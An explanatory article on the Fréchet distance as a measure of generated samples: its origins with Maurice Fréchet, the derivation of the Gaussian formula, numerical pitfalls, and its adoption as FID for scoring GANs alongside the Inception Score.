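# The Fréchet distance as a measure of generated samples, and its limits on low-dimensional synthetic benchmarks

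## What is the Fréchet distance, and why are generated samples hard to score?

The Fréchet distance (FD) measures how far the mean and covariance of a set of generated samples are from those of a set of real ones. It uses no other information about the samples. Lower is better, and zero means that the two sets have the same mean and covariance. Researchers use FD to score generative models, especially image generators. For images, they compute it on the outputs of an image-recognition network called Inception-v3 and call the result the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). They have also computed FD directly on small artificial datasets, such as a ring or a grid of narrow Gaussian (bell-shaped) clumps in the plane, where errors can be seen by plotting the samples.

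### Generative models and adversarial training

A generative model produces new samples after training on real examples, such as photographs or points in the plane. Ideally, the samples follow the same distribution as the real examples, meaning they include the same kinds of thing in the same proportions.

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the kind of model for which the FD became the usual score. A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two neural networks. The generator G takes a list of random numbers z and turns it into a sample G(z). The discriminator D takes a sample x, real or generated, and outputs D(x), its estimate of the probability that x is real. Training alternates between them. One step adjusts D to label real and generated samples more accurately, and the next adjusts G so that D makes more mistakes. Goodfellow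 and colleagues compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. In symbols the two networks play

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))],$$

where the first average runs over real samples and the second over the random input. *Generative Models* (2026) describes the attraction of this set-up: it replaces the intractable problem of estimating a density with classification, which neural networks do well.

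A GAN's loss is a poor basis for ranking generators because it depends on a partly trained discriminator that differs from one GAN to another. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that, for a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator outputs p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x)), where p_data and p_g are the densities of real and generated samples. Against that discriminator, the generator's loss reaches its minimum of −log 4 only when the two distributions are identical. But training a discriminator to completion at every step takes too much computation, and on a finite dataset it would overfit, so in their experiments they took a single discriminator step for each generator step.

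### Why there is no likelihood to check

A standard way to test a statistical model of data is to set some real examples aside, compute the probability density the model assigns to each, and average the logarithms. This average log-likelihood is useful for detecting omissions, because if the model assigns almost no density to some kind of real example, any such example in the test set contributes a hugely negative logarithm.

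A GAN produces samples but gives no formula for their density. *Learning in Implicit Generative Models* (Mohamed and Lakshminarayanan, 2016) calls such a model implicit, as opposed to a prescribed model, which comes with a formula for the density of any x. A weather simulator is also an implicit model. An implicit model does generally have a density, but computing it means finding every input z that the generator maps below x in all coordinates, adding up the probability of those z, and then differentiating once with respect to each coordinate of x. When the generator is a deep network, nobody can find that region of z, and even a small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 coordinates to differentiate in.

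An early workaround estimated the density from samples. Goodfellow and colleagues centred a small Gaussian on each generated sample (a Parzen window) and used the resulting mixture to compute a log-likelihood for test images. Their model scored 225 on the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits, against 214 for the best of three earlier models, and 2057 on a dataset of faces, against 2110 for the best rival. They warned that the method has fairly high variance and does badly in high-dimensional spaces, but said they knew of nothing better.

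Later work was more critical of Parzen estimates. The review *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2018) reports that they need a very large number of samples to come close to a model's true log-likelihood, even on image patches of 6 by 6 pixels. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) found that log-likelihood, Parzen estimates and the visual quality of samples are largely independent when the data are high-dimensional, so a model can do well on one and badly on the other two. It recommended generally avoiding Parzen estimates.

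That leaves only the samples to compare, one set from the data and one from the generator. Mohamed and Lakshminarayanan point out that any method for comparing two sets of samples can still be used. Some of these methods compare moments, which are averages of powers and products of the coordinates. The FD uses only the first- and second-order moments.

### Two ways to fail

A generator of handwritten digits can fail in at least two ways. It might produce grey smudges that nobody could read as digits, or it might produce crisp, legible threes and no other digit. Someone who inspects the samples one at a time, asking whether each looks real, will miss the second failure because every three looks fine and the problem is the missing digits.

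The second failure is mode collapse, in which a generator produces no samples from some of the data's modes. A mode is a region where the data concentrate. *Diverse Image Synthesis from Semantic Layouts via Conditional IMLE* (2018) defines it as a local maximum of the probability density, and each component of a mixture of well-separated Gaussians has one. *A Review on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020) describes the extreme case, where the generator produces the same sample over and over. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) calls complete collapse rare in practice and partial collapse common, and gives the example of a generator whose images show the same dog from different angles.

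Both failures are easy to see in two dimensions, for example when the real data form eight tight clusters on a circle. A generator with poor samples scatters points in the empty space between the clusters. A collapsed generator puts all its points inside one or a few clusters and leaves the others empty.

The proof that the generator's best solution is an exact copy of the data assumes a discriminator that is always at its optimum, so it doesn't rule out collapse during training. If the discriminator is held fixed, the generator gets the lowest loss by sending every z to whichever point currently has the highest D(x), and its objective doesn't reward variety. The next discriminator updates then lower D at that point, and the generator's output moves elsewhere. *Generative Adversarial Networks and Adversarial Autoencoders* (2021) describes this happening in an experiment by Metz and colleagues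 on a mixture of Gaussians, where all the output sits on one component at one stage of training and on another later. Goodfellow and colleagues had already named the problem "the Helvetica scenario" in 2014 and warned against training G too much without updating D.

A useful score should therefore react to both failures. The FD may do so, because points scattered widely outside the data increase the spread of the generated set, and a collapse onto one clump reduces it. How well it detects either failure depends on how much that failure changes the set's mean and covariance.

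### Mean, variance and covariance

Take four points in the plane: (1, 2), (2, 1), (4, 5) and (5, 4). Their mean is the average of each coordinate, which gives (3, 3). The variance of a coordinate is the average squared deviation from its mean. The first coordinates deviate by −2, −1, 1 and 2, so their variance is (4 + 1 + 1 + 4) / 4 = 2.5, and the second coordinates have the same variance. The covariance is the average product of the two deviations. Here every product is 2, so the covariance is 2. It is positive because points that lie to the right also tend to lie high. The usual way to write all this down is a mean vector and a covariance matrix, with the variances on the diagonal:

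$$\mu = \begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 2.5 & 2 \\ 2 & 2.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix gives the variance in every direction, not just along the two axes. The variance is 4.5 along the rising diagonal and 0.5 perpendicular to it. These values correspond to an ellipse centred on (3, 3) that is three times as long as it is wide, because 4.5 is nine times 0.5 and length scales with the square root of variance.

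The points form two pairs, one near (1.5, 1.5) and one near (4.5, 4.5), with nothing in between. The mean and covariance don't reflect this gap. A Gaussian with the same mean and covariance is densest at (3, 3), in the middle of the gap. The mean and covariance also leave out whether a distribution leans to one side, how often it produces extreme values, and how many modes it has. They determine a Gaussian completely, but many different non-Gaussian distributions share the same mean and covariance.

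On a two-dimensional dataset, the FD summarizes each set of points by two means, two variances and one covariance. It compares only these five numbers, however many points the generator produces.

### Where the name comes from

Two quantities are called the "Fréchet distance", and the better-known one is unrelated to generated samples. *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (Wu, 2026) traces both to the French mathematician Maurice Fréchet and translates the original texts.

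The older one comes from Fréchet's doctoral thesis of 1906, which aimed to do analysis on sets of any objects, including curves, as long as a distance between them could be defined. For two curves, suppose a point moves along each from start to end, at a speed that can vary but never backwards. The Fréchet distance is the smallest that the largest gap between the two points can be made by varying their speeds. The standard illustration is a person walking along one curve and a dog along the other, with neither allowed to turn back. The distance is the length of the shortest leash that lets both finish. Fréchet remarked that his definition did not provide a way to compute this number. Helmut Alt and Michael Godau developed an efficient method for polygonal curves in the 1990s, and the curve distance has been widely used in computational geometry since.

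The FD descends from Fréchet's 1957 paper on the distance between two probability distributions, which developed an idea of his friend Paul Lévy. Fixing the distributions of two random numbers X and Y doesn't determine how they occur together. Large values of X may come with large values of Y, or with small ones, or the two may be unrelated. Each possible joint distribution gives a root-mean-square gap between X and Y, and the distance between the two original distributions is the smallest such gap. This quantity is now usually called the 2-Wasserstein distance (W2), after another of the people who worked on it.

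Fréchet showed that once the means and standard deviations are fixed, the gap depends only on the correlation between X and Y, and is smallest when that correlation is highest. If the two distributions differ only by a shift and a stretch, the correlation can reach 1, and the squared distance is the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. For example, two Gaussians with means 0 and 3 and standard deviations 1 and 2 have a squared distance of 9 + 1 = 10. Fréchet noted that the same rule holds between two uniform distributions, or between two Laplace distributions.

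Fréchet's detailed results concerned single random numbers. Dowson and Landau (1982), in *The Fréchet distance between multivariate normal distributions*, extended the Gaussian case to any number of dimensions, with covariance matrices in place of standard deviations. Their formula, which people now apply to generated samples, has one term for the means and one for the covariances. It gives d², the square of the distance, and the machine-learning literature reports this squared value. For example, the function *torchaudio.functional.frechet_distance* in the widely used PyTorch library returns d², although its name doesn't mention the square, and its documentation cites Dowson and Landau.

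Because the FD is squared, it is not strictly a distance. A mathematical distance obeys the triangle inequality, which says that going directly from A to C is never longer than going through B. The squared version can break this rule. For example, three Gaussians with equal covariances and means at 0, 1 and 2 have squared distances of 1 between neighbours and 4 between the outer two, which is more than the total of 2 through the middle one. The squaring also means that a generator with an FD of 4 is only twice as far from the data as one with an FD of 1.

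The curve distance and the law distance both match up two objects in the most favourable way and then measure the remaining gaps. But the curve distance takes the worst gap and respects the order of points along a curve, whereas the law distance averages the squared gaps between sets that have no order. Wu gives an example where the two distances differ. One law is uniform between 0 and 1, and the other is the law of the square root of such a uniform number. Listed from lowest to highest, the values of both laws run along the same segment from 0 to 1, so the curve distance between them is zero, because it permits any change of speed. But the laws have different means, 1/2 and 2/3, and the squared distance of 1957 between them is 1/30. The difference matters when choosing software, because shuffling a list of generated samples leaves the FD unchanged, while a routine written for curves would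 treat the shuffled list as a new path and generally return a different number.

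## How is the distance computed from two sets of samples?

The FD is the square of the 2-Wasserstein distance (W2) between two Gaussians, one with the mean and covariance of the real samples and the other with those of the generated samples. Computing it requires only the means, the covariance matrices and a formula for W2 between Gaussians. The derivation of that formula also shows how to interpret the FD when the samples aren't Gaussian.

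### Couplings

A coupling of two distributions is a joint distribution for a pair (X, Y), in which X alone follows the first distribution and Y alone follows the second. Panaretos and Zemel (2018), in *Statistical Aspects of Wasserstein Distances*, describe a coupling as a plan for moving mass: for each pair of locations x and y, it specifies how much of the mass at x goes to y. If moving a unit of mass costs the square of the distance it travels, then the squared W2 is the lowest possible average cost:

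$$W_2^2(P, Q) = \min_{X \sim P,\; Y \sim Q} \mathbb{E}\,\|X - Y\|^2.$$

Suppose two real points lie at 0 and 2 on a line, and two generated points lie at 1 and 3. Matching 0 with 1 and 2 with 3 moves each point by 1, so the average squared distance is 1. Matching 0 with 3 and 2 with 1 gives an average of (9 + 1) / 2 = 5. A coupling can also split the mass. Sending half of each real point's mass to each generated point gives an average of 3. The first matching has the smallest average, so the squared W2 is 1.

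For two finite sets of samples, a linear program can find the optimal coupling. The problem is NP-hard for arbitrary distributions, as *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization with Wasserstein Barycenters* (2022) notes. Panaretos and Zemel single out two important cases with explicit formulas: distributions on a line, and Gaussians in any number of dimensions.

### The formula in one dimension

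Fréchet's rule for single numbers follows from expanding a square. Let X and Y have means μ_r and μ_g and standard deviations σ_r and σ_g, where r stands for real and g for generated. For every coupling,

$$\mathbb{E}(X - Y)^2 = (\mu_r - \mu_g)^2 + \sigma_r^2 + \sigma_g^2 - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(X, Y).$$

Only the covariance depends on the coupling, and it is at most σ_r σ_g, so the cost is at least

$$(\mu_r - \mu_g)^2 + (\sigma_r - \sigma_g)^2.$$

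The coupling Y = μ_g + (σ_g / σ_r)(X − μ_r) reaches this minimum, and Y is Gaussian whenever X is. In the earlier example of Gaussians with means 0 and 3 and standard deviations 1 and 2, this coupling maps each x to 3 + 2x.

### The formula in more dimensions

*Poolformer* (Gallo Fernández, 2025), a master's thesis on audio generation, gives the general derivation. Like the one-dimensional derivation, it first separates out the means and then finds the coupling whose covariance makes the distance smallest.

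The vector X − Y is the sum of a constant, μ_r − μ_g, and a part that averages to zero. When its squared length is expanded, the cross term averages to zero too. So every coupling pays the same ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² for the difference in means, and it is enough to study variables whose means are zero. For these,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|X - Y\|^2 = \mathrm{Tr}\,\Sigma_r + \mathrm{Tr}\,\Sigma_g - 2\,\mathrm{Tr}\,C.$$

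The trace Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, so Tr Σ_r is the total variance of the real data. The cross-covariance matrix C holds the covariance of each coordinate of X with each coordinate of Y. The coupling affects only C, and the best coupling has the largest Tr C.

There is a limit to how large Tr C can be, because X and Y together form one long random vector, and no random vector has a negative variance in any direction. When Σ_r and Σ_g are invertible, this condition is equivalent to

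$$C = \Sigma_r^{1/2} K\, \Sigma_g^{1/2} \quad \text{for some matrix } K \text{ that never lengthens a vector.}$$

Here Σ^½ is the matrix square root, the symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues that gives Σ when multiplied by itself. In one dimension, K is the correlation between X and Y, which lies between −1 and 1.

It remains to choose K. Write A for the product Σ_g^½ Σ_r^½, so that Tr C = Tr(KA). A singular value decomposition factors A into U D Vᵀ, where U and V are rotations or reflections and D is diagonal with non-negative entries, the singular values. Reordering the product inside the trace gives Tr(MD), with M = Vᵀ K U. Since M never lengthens a vector either, none of its diagonal entries exceeds 1, and Tr(MD) is at most the sum of the singular values. The choice K = V Uᵀ makes M the identity matrix and reaches that maximum. The singular values of A are the square roots of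 the eigenvalues of AᵀA. Call this matrix S. It equals Σ_r^½ Σ_g Σ_r^½, and the largest possible Tr C is the trace of its square root. Putting everything together,

$$\mathrm{FD} = \|\mu_r - \mu_g\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\,\Sigma_r + \mathrm{Tr}\,\Sigma_g - 2\,\mathrm{Tr}\,S^{1/2}.$$

The derivation assumes Gaussian distributions only to show that the best C is achievable. For any C that satisfies the variance condition, some jointly Gaussian pair (X, Y) has C as its cross-covariance. For other distributions, such a pair may not exist.

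The best coupling sends each real point x to a single destination,

$$T(x) = \mu_g + \Sigma_r^{-1/2}\, S^{1/2}\, \Sigma_r^{-1/2}\,(x - \mu_r),$$

so the FD is the average squared distance that points of the real Gaussian travel under T. Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, use this to locate a discrepancy. They measure the squared movement along one direction at a time, and the amounts along any full set of perpendicular directions add up to the FD.

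### The procedure

Given two sets of samples, the computation goes as follows.

1. Express both sets in the same feature space. For a ring or grid this can be the plane itself, and for images it is usually the outputs of a trained network.
2. Compute the mean vector of each set.
3. Compute the covariance matrix of each set.
4. Add up the squared differences between the two mean vectors.
5. Multiply the two covariance matrices, find the eigenvalues of the product, and add up the square roots of the eigenvalues.
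6. Take the result of step 4, add the traces of both covariance matrices, and subtract twice the result of step 5.

The result is called the plug-in estimate because it uses sample means and covariances in place of the true ones. Its error depends on the number of samples.

Step 5 uses the plain product Σ_r Σ_g instead of the formula's symmetric product S = Σ_r^½ Σ_g Σ_r^½. Hamm and Korzeniowski (2023) explain in *On Wasserstein distances for affine transformations of random vectors* that the two have the same eigenvalues. Multiplying two square matrices in either order gives the same eigenvalues, and moving one factor Σ_r^½ from the end of S to the front gives Σ_r Σ_g. The trace of the square root is the sum of the square roots of the eigenvalues, so it is also the same for both. Dowson and Landau wrote their formula with the plain product.

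A program can also follow the formula literally and compute matrix square roots. For a covariance matrix, this means finding its perpendicular axes and the variance along each, and replacing each variance with its square root. Taking the root of each entry would be wrong. The matrix from the four-point example, with variances 2.5 and covariance 2, has the square root

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2.5 & 2 \\ 2 & 2.5 \end{pmatrix}^{1/2} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.414 & 0.707 \\ 0.707 & 1.414 \end{pmatrix},$$

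whereas the roots of the separate entries are 1.581 and 1.414.

### Near-singular covariances

A covariance matrix is singular when the samples have no spread in some direction. This always happens when there are too few samples for the number of dimensions. For example, 1,000 images described by the 2,048 features that FID uses have zero variance in at least 1,049 perpendicular directions. It also happens when a generator collapses onto a line or a point.

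The formula also works for singular matrices. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (Peyré, 2025) extends the proof to them by adding a small number η to each variance and letting η shrink to zero. If a generator always produces the same point, Σ_g is zero and the FD is the squared distance between the means plus the total variance of the real data. Peyré contrasts the FD with the Fisher–Rao distance, another way to compare covariance matrices, which becomes infinite when one matrix loses all its variance in some direction.

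Rounding can turn an eigenvalue that should be exactly zero into a tiny negative number, whose square root is imaginary, or a tiny positive number, whose square root is much larger. With variances of around 1, single-precision arithmetic makes errors of roughly 10⁻⁷, and the square root of 10⁻⁷ is about 0.0003. A thousand such errors add 0.3 to the result of step 5 and change the FD by 0.6. In double precision, the errors are around 10⁻¹⁶ and their square roots around 10⁻⁸, which is usually harmless.

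Genuine small errors in a variance also matter more where the variance is close to zero. *Geometry-Aware Discretization Error of Diffusion Models* (Hurault, Moreau and Peyré, 2026) derives how imperfect sampling steps affect the FD. Where the real variance is λ, a small variance error Δ contributes about Δ²/(4λ), and directions with zero variance need a separate calculation. In one dimension, overstating a variance of 1 by 0.01 adds only 0.000025 to the FD, but producing a variance of 0.01 where the real data have none adds 0.01, which is 400 times as much.

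One remedy is to add a small fixed η to the diagonal of both matrices, as in Peyré's proof, except that the proof lets η shrink to zero. This slightly changes the result. If the real variance in some direction is 1 and the generated variance is 0, that direction should contribute 1, but with η = 10⁻⁶ it contributes about 0.998.

Another result in Peyré's book avoids the square roots. If A and B are any matrices with AAᵀ = Σ_r and BBᵀ = Σ_g, the sum in step 5 equals the sum of the singular values of AᵀB. To get A and B from the two sets of samples, the program subtracts each set's mean, writes the samples as columns, and divides by the square root of their number. Singular values are never negative, and the program doesn't take their roots, so small rounding errors stay small.

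### Two examples in the plane

With two coordinates, the whole calculation fits on a few lines. A 2-by-2 matrix M whose eigenvalues are p² and q² has trace p² + q² and determinant p²q². Since (p + q)² = p² + q² + 2pq, the sum of the roots is

$$\mathrm{Tr}\,\sqrt{M} = \sqrt{\mathrm{Tr}\,M + 2\sqrt{\det M}}.$$

For the first example, let the real data have variance 4 along the first axis, variance 1 along the second, and no covariance. Let the generated data have variance 1 along both axes, no covariance, and a mean one unit away along the first axis. The product of the covariance matrices has trace 5 and determinant 4, so the sum of the square roots of its eigenvalues is √(5 + 2√4) = 3. The covariance part of the FD is 5 + 2 − 2 × 3 = 1 and the squared difference of the means is 1, so the FD is 2.

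Because neither dataset here has any covariance between coordinates, the FD can be checked by applying the one-dimensional formula to each axis and adding the results. The standard deviations are 2 and 1 on the first axis and equal on the second, so the difference in spread contributes 1 on the first axis and 0 on the second. All of the FD comes from the first axis, half from the shift in the mean and half from the difference in spread.

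For the second example, keep the same real data and turn the generated data's ellipse by 45 degrees, with both means at zero:

$$\Sigma_r = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma_g = \begin{pmatrix} 2.5 & 1.5 \\ 1.5 & 2.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma_r \Sigma_g = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 6 \\ 1.5 & 2.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The product has trace 12.5 and determinant 25 − 9 = 16, so the sum of the roots is √(12.5 + 8) = √20.5 ≈ 4.528. Each ellipse has a total variance of 5, and

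$$\mathrm{FD} = 5 + 5 - 2\sqrt{20.5} \approx 0.945.$$

Hamm and Korzeniowski give a general formula for the FD between an ellipse and a turned copy of it. If the variances along the ellipse's axes are a and b and the angle is θ, the FD is 2(a + b) − 2√(4ab + (a − b)² cos² θ). In this example, the FD reaches its maximum of 2 at 90 degrees, where the long and short axes have swapped places. When a and b are equal, the FD is zero at every angle because turning a circle doesn't change it.

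The optimal map T moves the first ellipse onto the second by stretching and squeezing it. A 45-degree rotation also turns one Gaussian into the other, but its average squared movement is about 2.93, roughly three times the FD. T sends the point (2, 0) to about (1.55, 0.66), while the rotation sends it to (1.41, 1.41). The FD is the smallest average squared movement of any map that turns one Gaussian into the other, so it doesn't depend on any intended pairing of points.

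In this example, a simplified score that ignored the covariances would depend on the choice of axes. Comparing only the variances along the original two axes, 4 and 1 against 2.5 and 2.5, would give 0.513. If the axes were turned by 22.5 degrees, halfway between the ellipses, both datasets would have the same variances and the simplified score would be zero. The full FD is 0.945 in either set of axes, since rotating both datasets together doesn't change it.

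### Squared units and the scale of the data

The FD is measured in the square of the data's units. An FD of 2 in the first example corresponds to a W2 of √2 ≈ 1.41 between the two Gaussians. Multiplying both datasets by c multiplies the difference of the means by c and the variances and covariances by c², so the FD is multiplied by c². Switching from metres to centimetres, for example, multiplies it by 10,000.

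Raw FD values from different datasets cannot be compared because the FD depends on the scale of the data. If a generator collapses completely and outputs only the centre point of the data, its FD equals the data's total variance. This is about 1 on a ring of narrow Gaussians with radius 1, about 4 on a ring with radius 2, and about 16 on a grid of 25 Gaussians whose centres are 2 units apart. An FD of 0.5 would therefore mean a serious error on the small ring but a minor one on the grid. Dividing the FD by the total variance of the real data removes this dependence and gives the collapsed generator a score of about 1 on all three datasets.

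Multiplying every coordinate by the same number leaves the ranking of generators unchanged, but rescaling the coordinates by different amounts can reverse it. Suppose one generator's only error is a shift of 1 along the first axis, and another's is a shift of 1.5 along the second. Their FDs are 1 and 2.25, so the first looks better. Doubling the first coordinate changes the FDs to 4 and 2.25, so the second looks better. The FD therefore depends on the relative scales of the coordinates, which determine how much each one counts. For image features, the network that computes them sets these scales.

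### What the FD implies about the true distributions

Real samples are rarely Gaussian, and neither are a generator's. In 1990 Matthias Gelbrich proved a result that holds anyway. For any two distributions P and Q with finite variances, the FD computed from their true means and covariances never exceeds the squared W2 between them:

$$\mathrm{FD}(P, Q) \;\le\; W_2^2(P, Q).$$

The derivation's upper bound on Tr C uses only means and covariances, so it applies to every coupling of every pair of distributions. The Gaussian pair has a coupling that reaches this bound, while other pairs may not. As Wu notes, the Gaussians therefore have the smallest transport cost among all pairs with the given means and covariances.

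If the true FD is 2, the distributions differ, and the bound implies that every way of turning one into the other moves points by an average squared distance of at least 2. If the true FD is zero, the means and covariances agree, but the distributions may still differ. These statements apply to the true means and covariances, but the plug-in estimate can be well above zero even for two sets of samples from the same distribution.

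The FD falls below the squared W2 by an amount that depends on the shapes of the distributions. Hamm and Korzeniowski tested this on a uniform distribution over a square, computing W2 numerically on a fine set of points. Rotating the square about one of its corners moved its mean, and the bound from the FD was close to the true distance. Rotating it about its centre left the mean and covariance unchanged, so the bound was zero at every angle, while the true distance increased until the rotation reached 45 degrees and then decreased.

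For invertible covariances, the formula is exact when the map T turns one distribution into the other, and only then. Two situations guarantee this:

- One distribution is a copy of the other after a shift and a stretch along perpendicular axes. The shape of the distribution doesn't matter, so this covers a ring of Gaussians and the same ring moved to the left.
- Both distributions are elliptical with the same radial profile. In an elliptical distribution the density is constant on nested ellipses (or ellipsoids), and the radial profile describes how the mass is spread from the centre outwards. Any two Gaussians qualify, as do two uniform distributions on filled ellipses, whatever their means and covariances.

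A ring or grid of separate Gaussians is not elliptical, so the FD on these datasets is only a lower bound unless the generator's error is a plain shift or stretch.

Even two elliptical distributions can be further apart than the formula gives if their radial profiles differ. Ansari and Rüschendorf (2026) calculate the extra distance in *Quadratic Wasserstein transport for elliptical distributions*. One of their examples uses the same ellipse as above, with variances 4 and 1, tilted by 45 degrees in opposite directions and with the centres 8 units apart. The formula gives a squared distance of 66, with 64 from the means and 2 from the covariances. But only the second distribution has an empty region in its middle, so the true squared W2 is about 66.56.

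The extra cost, which the FD leaves out, is small there but can be large when one distribution has heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are common. Ansari and Rüschendorf compared a Gaussian with a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has much heavier tails. When the two have the same covariance matrix, the extra cost is, by their figures, about 20% of the total variance in 2 dimensions, 33% in 100 dimensions and 40% in a million.

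## How did it become the standard score for image generators?

Many early GAN papers printed a page of samples and left readers to judge them by eye. In *Improved Techniques for Training GANs*, Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues (2016) paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to tell generated images from real ones. The results depended on the task's set-up and the workers' motivation, and they changed drastically when workers received feedback on their mistakes and got better at spotting flaws. So Salimans and colleagues also proposed an automatic score, and FID appeared a year later as an improvement on it.

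### The Inception Score

The automatic score uses Inception-v3, which sorts photographs into the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet dataset. For each generated image x, the network outputs a probability p(y|x) for every label y. If the image shows a recognizable object, one label should get most of the probability. If the generator produces varied images, the average of these probabilities over all images, p(y), should be spread across many labels. The Inception Score combines the two conditions:

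$$\mathrm{IS} = \exp\Big(\mathbb{E}_x\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p(y \mid x)\,\|\,p(y)\big)\Big).$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Higher scores are better, and the maximum is the number of categories. Suppose the network gives every image a single label with probability 1. The score is 10 if the labels are spread evenly over ten categories, and 1 if every image gets the same label.

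Salimans and colleagues checked the score against their workers' judgments on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. The workers correctly told real images from generated ones 78.7% of the time. Their accuracy fell to 71.4% when the generated images were limited to the top 1% by Inception Score, so high-scoring images were somewhat harder to spot. Salimans and colleagues recommended using about 50,000 samples and warned against training a generator to maximize the score, which would produce images that score higher without looking better.

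The main weakness of the Inception Score is that its formula uses no real images. It rewards variety across ImageNet's categories whether or not the real data have it, and it does not measure variety within a category. Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Are GANs Created Equal?* that a generator that produces only one image per category can get a perfect score.

The Inception Score can rate poor samples above real photographs. Bińkowski, Sutherland and colleagues (2018), in *Demystifying MMD GANs*, trained eight GANs on the LSUN Bedrooms dataset and scored them alongside real test photographs. The real photographs had an Inception Score of 2.36, lower than that of any of the eight GANs. One GAN that produced clearly poor samples scored 2.40. Its FID was 293, compared with 2.5 for the real photographs.

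### From labels to features

*GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues, 2017) was mainly about a method of training GANs with separate learning rates for the generator and the discriminator. It introduced FID as a way to tell whether the method helped.

Heusel and colleagues started from the fact that two distributions are the same exactly when every function in a rich enough family has the same average under both. The classical way to use this fact is to compare moments. They compared the moments of an Inception layer's outputs instead of the pixels, so that the comparison would reflect visible content, and used only the mean and covariance "for practical reasons". They treated the features as Gaussian because the Gaussian has the highest entropy of all distributions with a given mean and covariance. They then computed the Fréchet distance between the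 two Gaussians.

To compute FID, a program resizes every image to 299 by 299 pixels, the input size of Inception-v3, and runs it through the network. It discards the label probabilities and keeps the 2,048 numbers from the last pooling layer, called pool3. It then computes the mean and covariance of these numbers for the real and generated images and applies the FD formula. Each set of images has 2,048 means and about 2.1 million distinct variances and covariances, compared with five numbers in total for a dataset in the plane. Heusel and colleagues used all the training images for the real side and 50,000 samples for the generated side. With too few samples, the plug-in estimate is biased upwards.

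The features are not really Gaussian. Bińkowski and colleagues noted that they are never negative and that typically about 2% of them are exactly zero.

### The distortion tests

To test FID, Heusel and colleagues damaged real images in six ways and checked whether the score got worse as the damage increased. They used CelebA, a dataset of about 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces. The reference mean and covariance came from all the images, and the damaged set was a random 50,000. The distortions, each at three increasing levels, were:

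- random noise, blended into the image with a weight of up to 75%;
- blur, with a standard deviation of up to 4;
- five black rectangles in random places, each up to 75% of the image size;
- a swirl that twists part of the image into a spiral;
- salt-and-pepper noise, which turns up to 30% of the pixels black or white;
- contamination, which replaces up to 75% of the faces with ImageNet photographs.

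FID rose with every increase in all six cases. The Inception Score sometimes fluctuated or stayed flat, and in the worst case it moved in the wrong direction. Contamination with ImageNet photographs is a problem for the Inception Score because they contain more recognizable objects from more categories than a set of faces does. Adding them therefore tends to raise the score while making the set less like CelebA.

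Bińkowski and colleagues repeated the experiment in a slightly different setting, and their results only partly agreed. They damaged the 160,000 training images of CelebA and compared them with 20,000 separate test images, then did the same with CIFAR-10. The Inception Score worsened steadily on more of the distortions than Heusel and colleagues had reported. They suggested that its erratic behaviour may depend heavily on the exact set-up. This weakens the distortion tests as evidence for preferring FID. The bedroom result is stronger evidence because it follows directly from leaving the real data out of the Inception Score's formula.

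Heusel and colleagues described FID as consistent with human judgement, but their experiment had no human raters, only distortions that anyone would agree are getting worse. None of the six distortions leaves out part of the data, as mode collapse does. Lucic and colleagues later tested this case on real images by keeping only the first k of a dataset's ten classes, with k from 1 to 10, and found that FID is highly sensitive to missing classes.

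### The first rankings

Heusel and colleagues then used FID to compare their training method with the usual one, on two kinds of GAN. DCGAN is an early convolutional design, and WGAN-GP is a later one with a different loss and a penalty that keeps the discriminator smooth. The best FIDs were:

| GAN and dataset | Separate learning rates | Usual training |
|---|---|---|
| DCGAN, CelebA | 12.5 | 21.4 |
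| DCGAN, CIFAR-10 | 36.9 | 37.7 |
| DCGAN, LSUN Bedrooms | 57.5 | 70.4 |
| WGAN-GP, CIFAR-10 | 24.8 | 29.3 |
| WGAN-GP, LSUN Bedrooms | 9.5 | 20.5 |

Separate learning rates gave a lower FID every time, though only 0.8 lower for DCGAN on CIFAR-10. The original table also has a row for SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, but its two FIDs are identical to those for CelebA, which looks like a copying error.

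Heusel and colleagues also used FID to produce these results. They computed it every 1,000 updates for DCGAN, took a falling FID as a sign of stable training when choosing learning rates, and stopped training when the best models' FID no longer fell. They did this for both methods, so neither had an unfair advantage. But each number in the table is the lowest of many measurements, and a typical run would do worse.

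### Tuning and large comparisons

FID spread quickly. In *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation*, Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021) described it as the most widely used measure of image generators. They attributed its popularity to its better handling of variety within a class, its reported agreement with human perception, and its speed and ease of use, since it doesn't require training a new classifier. A research group can also share the reference mean and covariance in a small file, so others don't have to process the real images again.

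With a score that was quick to compute, researchers could compare GANs on a large scale. Lucic and colleagues, at Google Brain, tested seven GANs on four datasets. For each GAN and dataset, they tried 100 random combinations of settings such as the learning rate. Every five epochs (passes through the training data), they computed the FID between 10,000 generated images and 10,000 test images, and kept the best value from each run. They then retrained the best model 50 times from different random starting weights to see how much its FID varied. Reproducing the experiments would take almost seven years on a single GPU.

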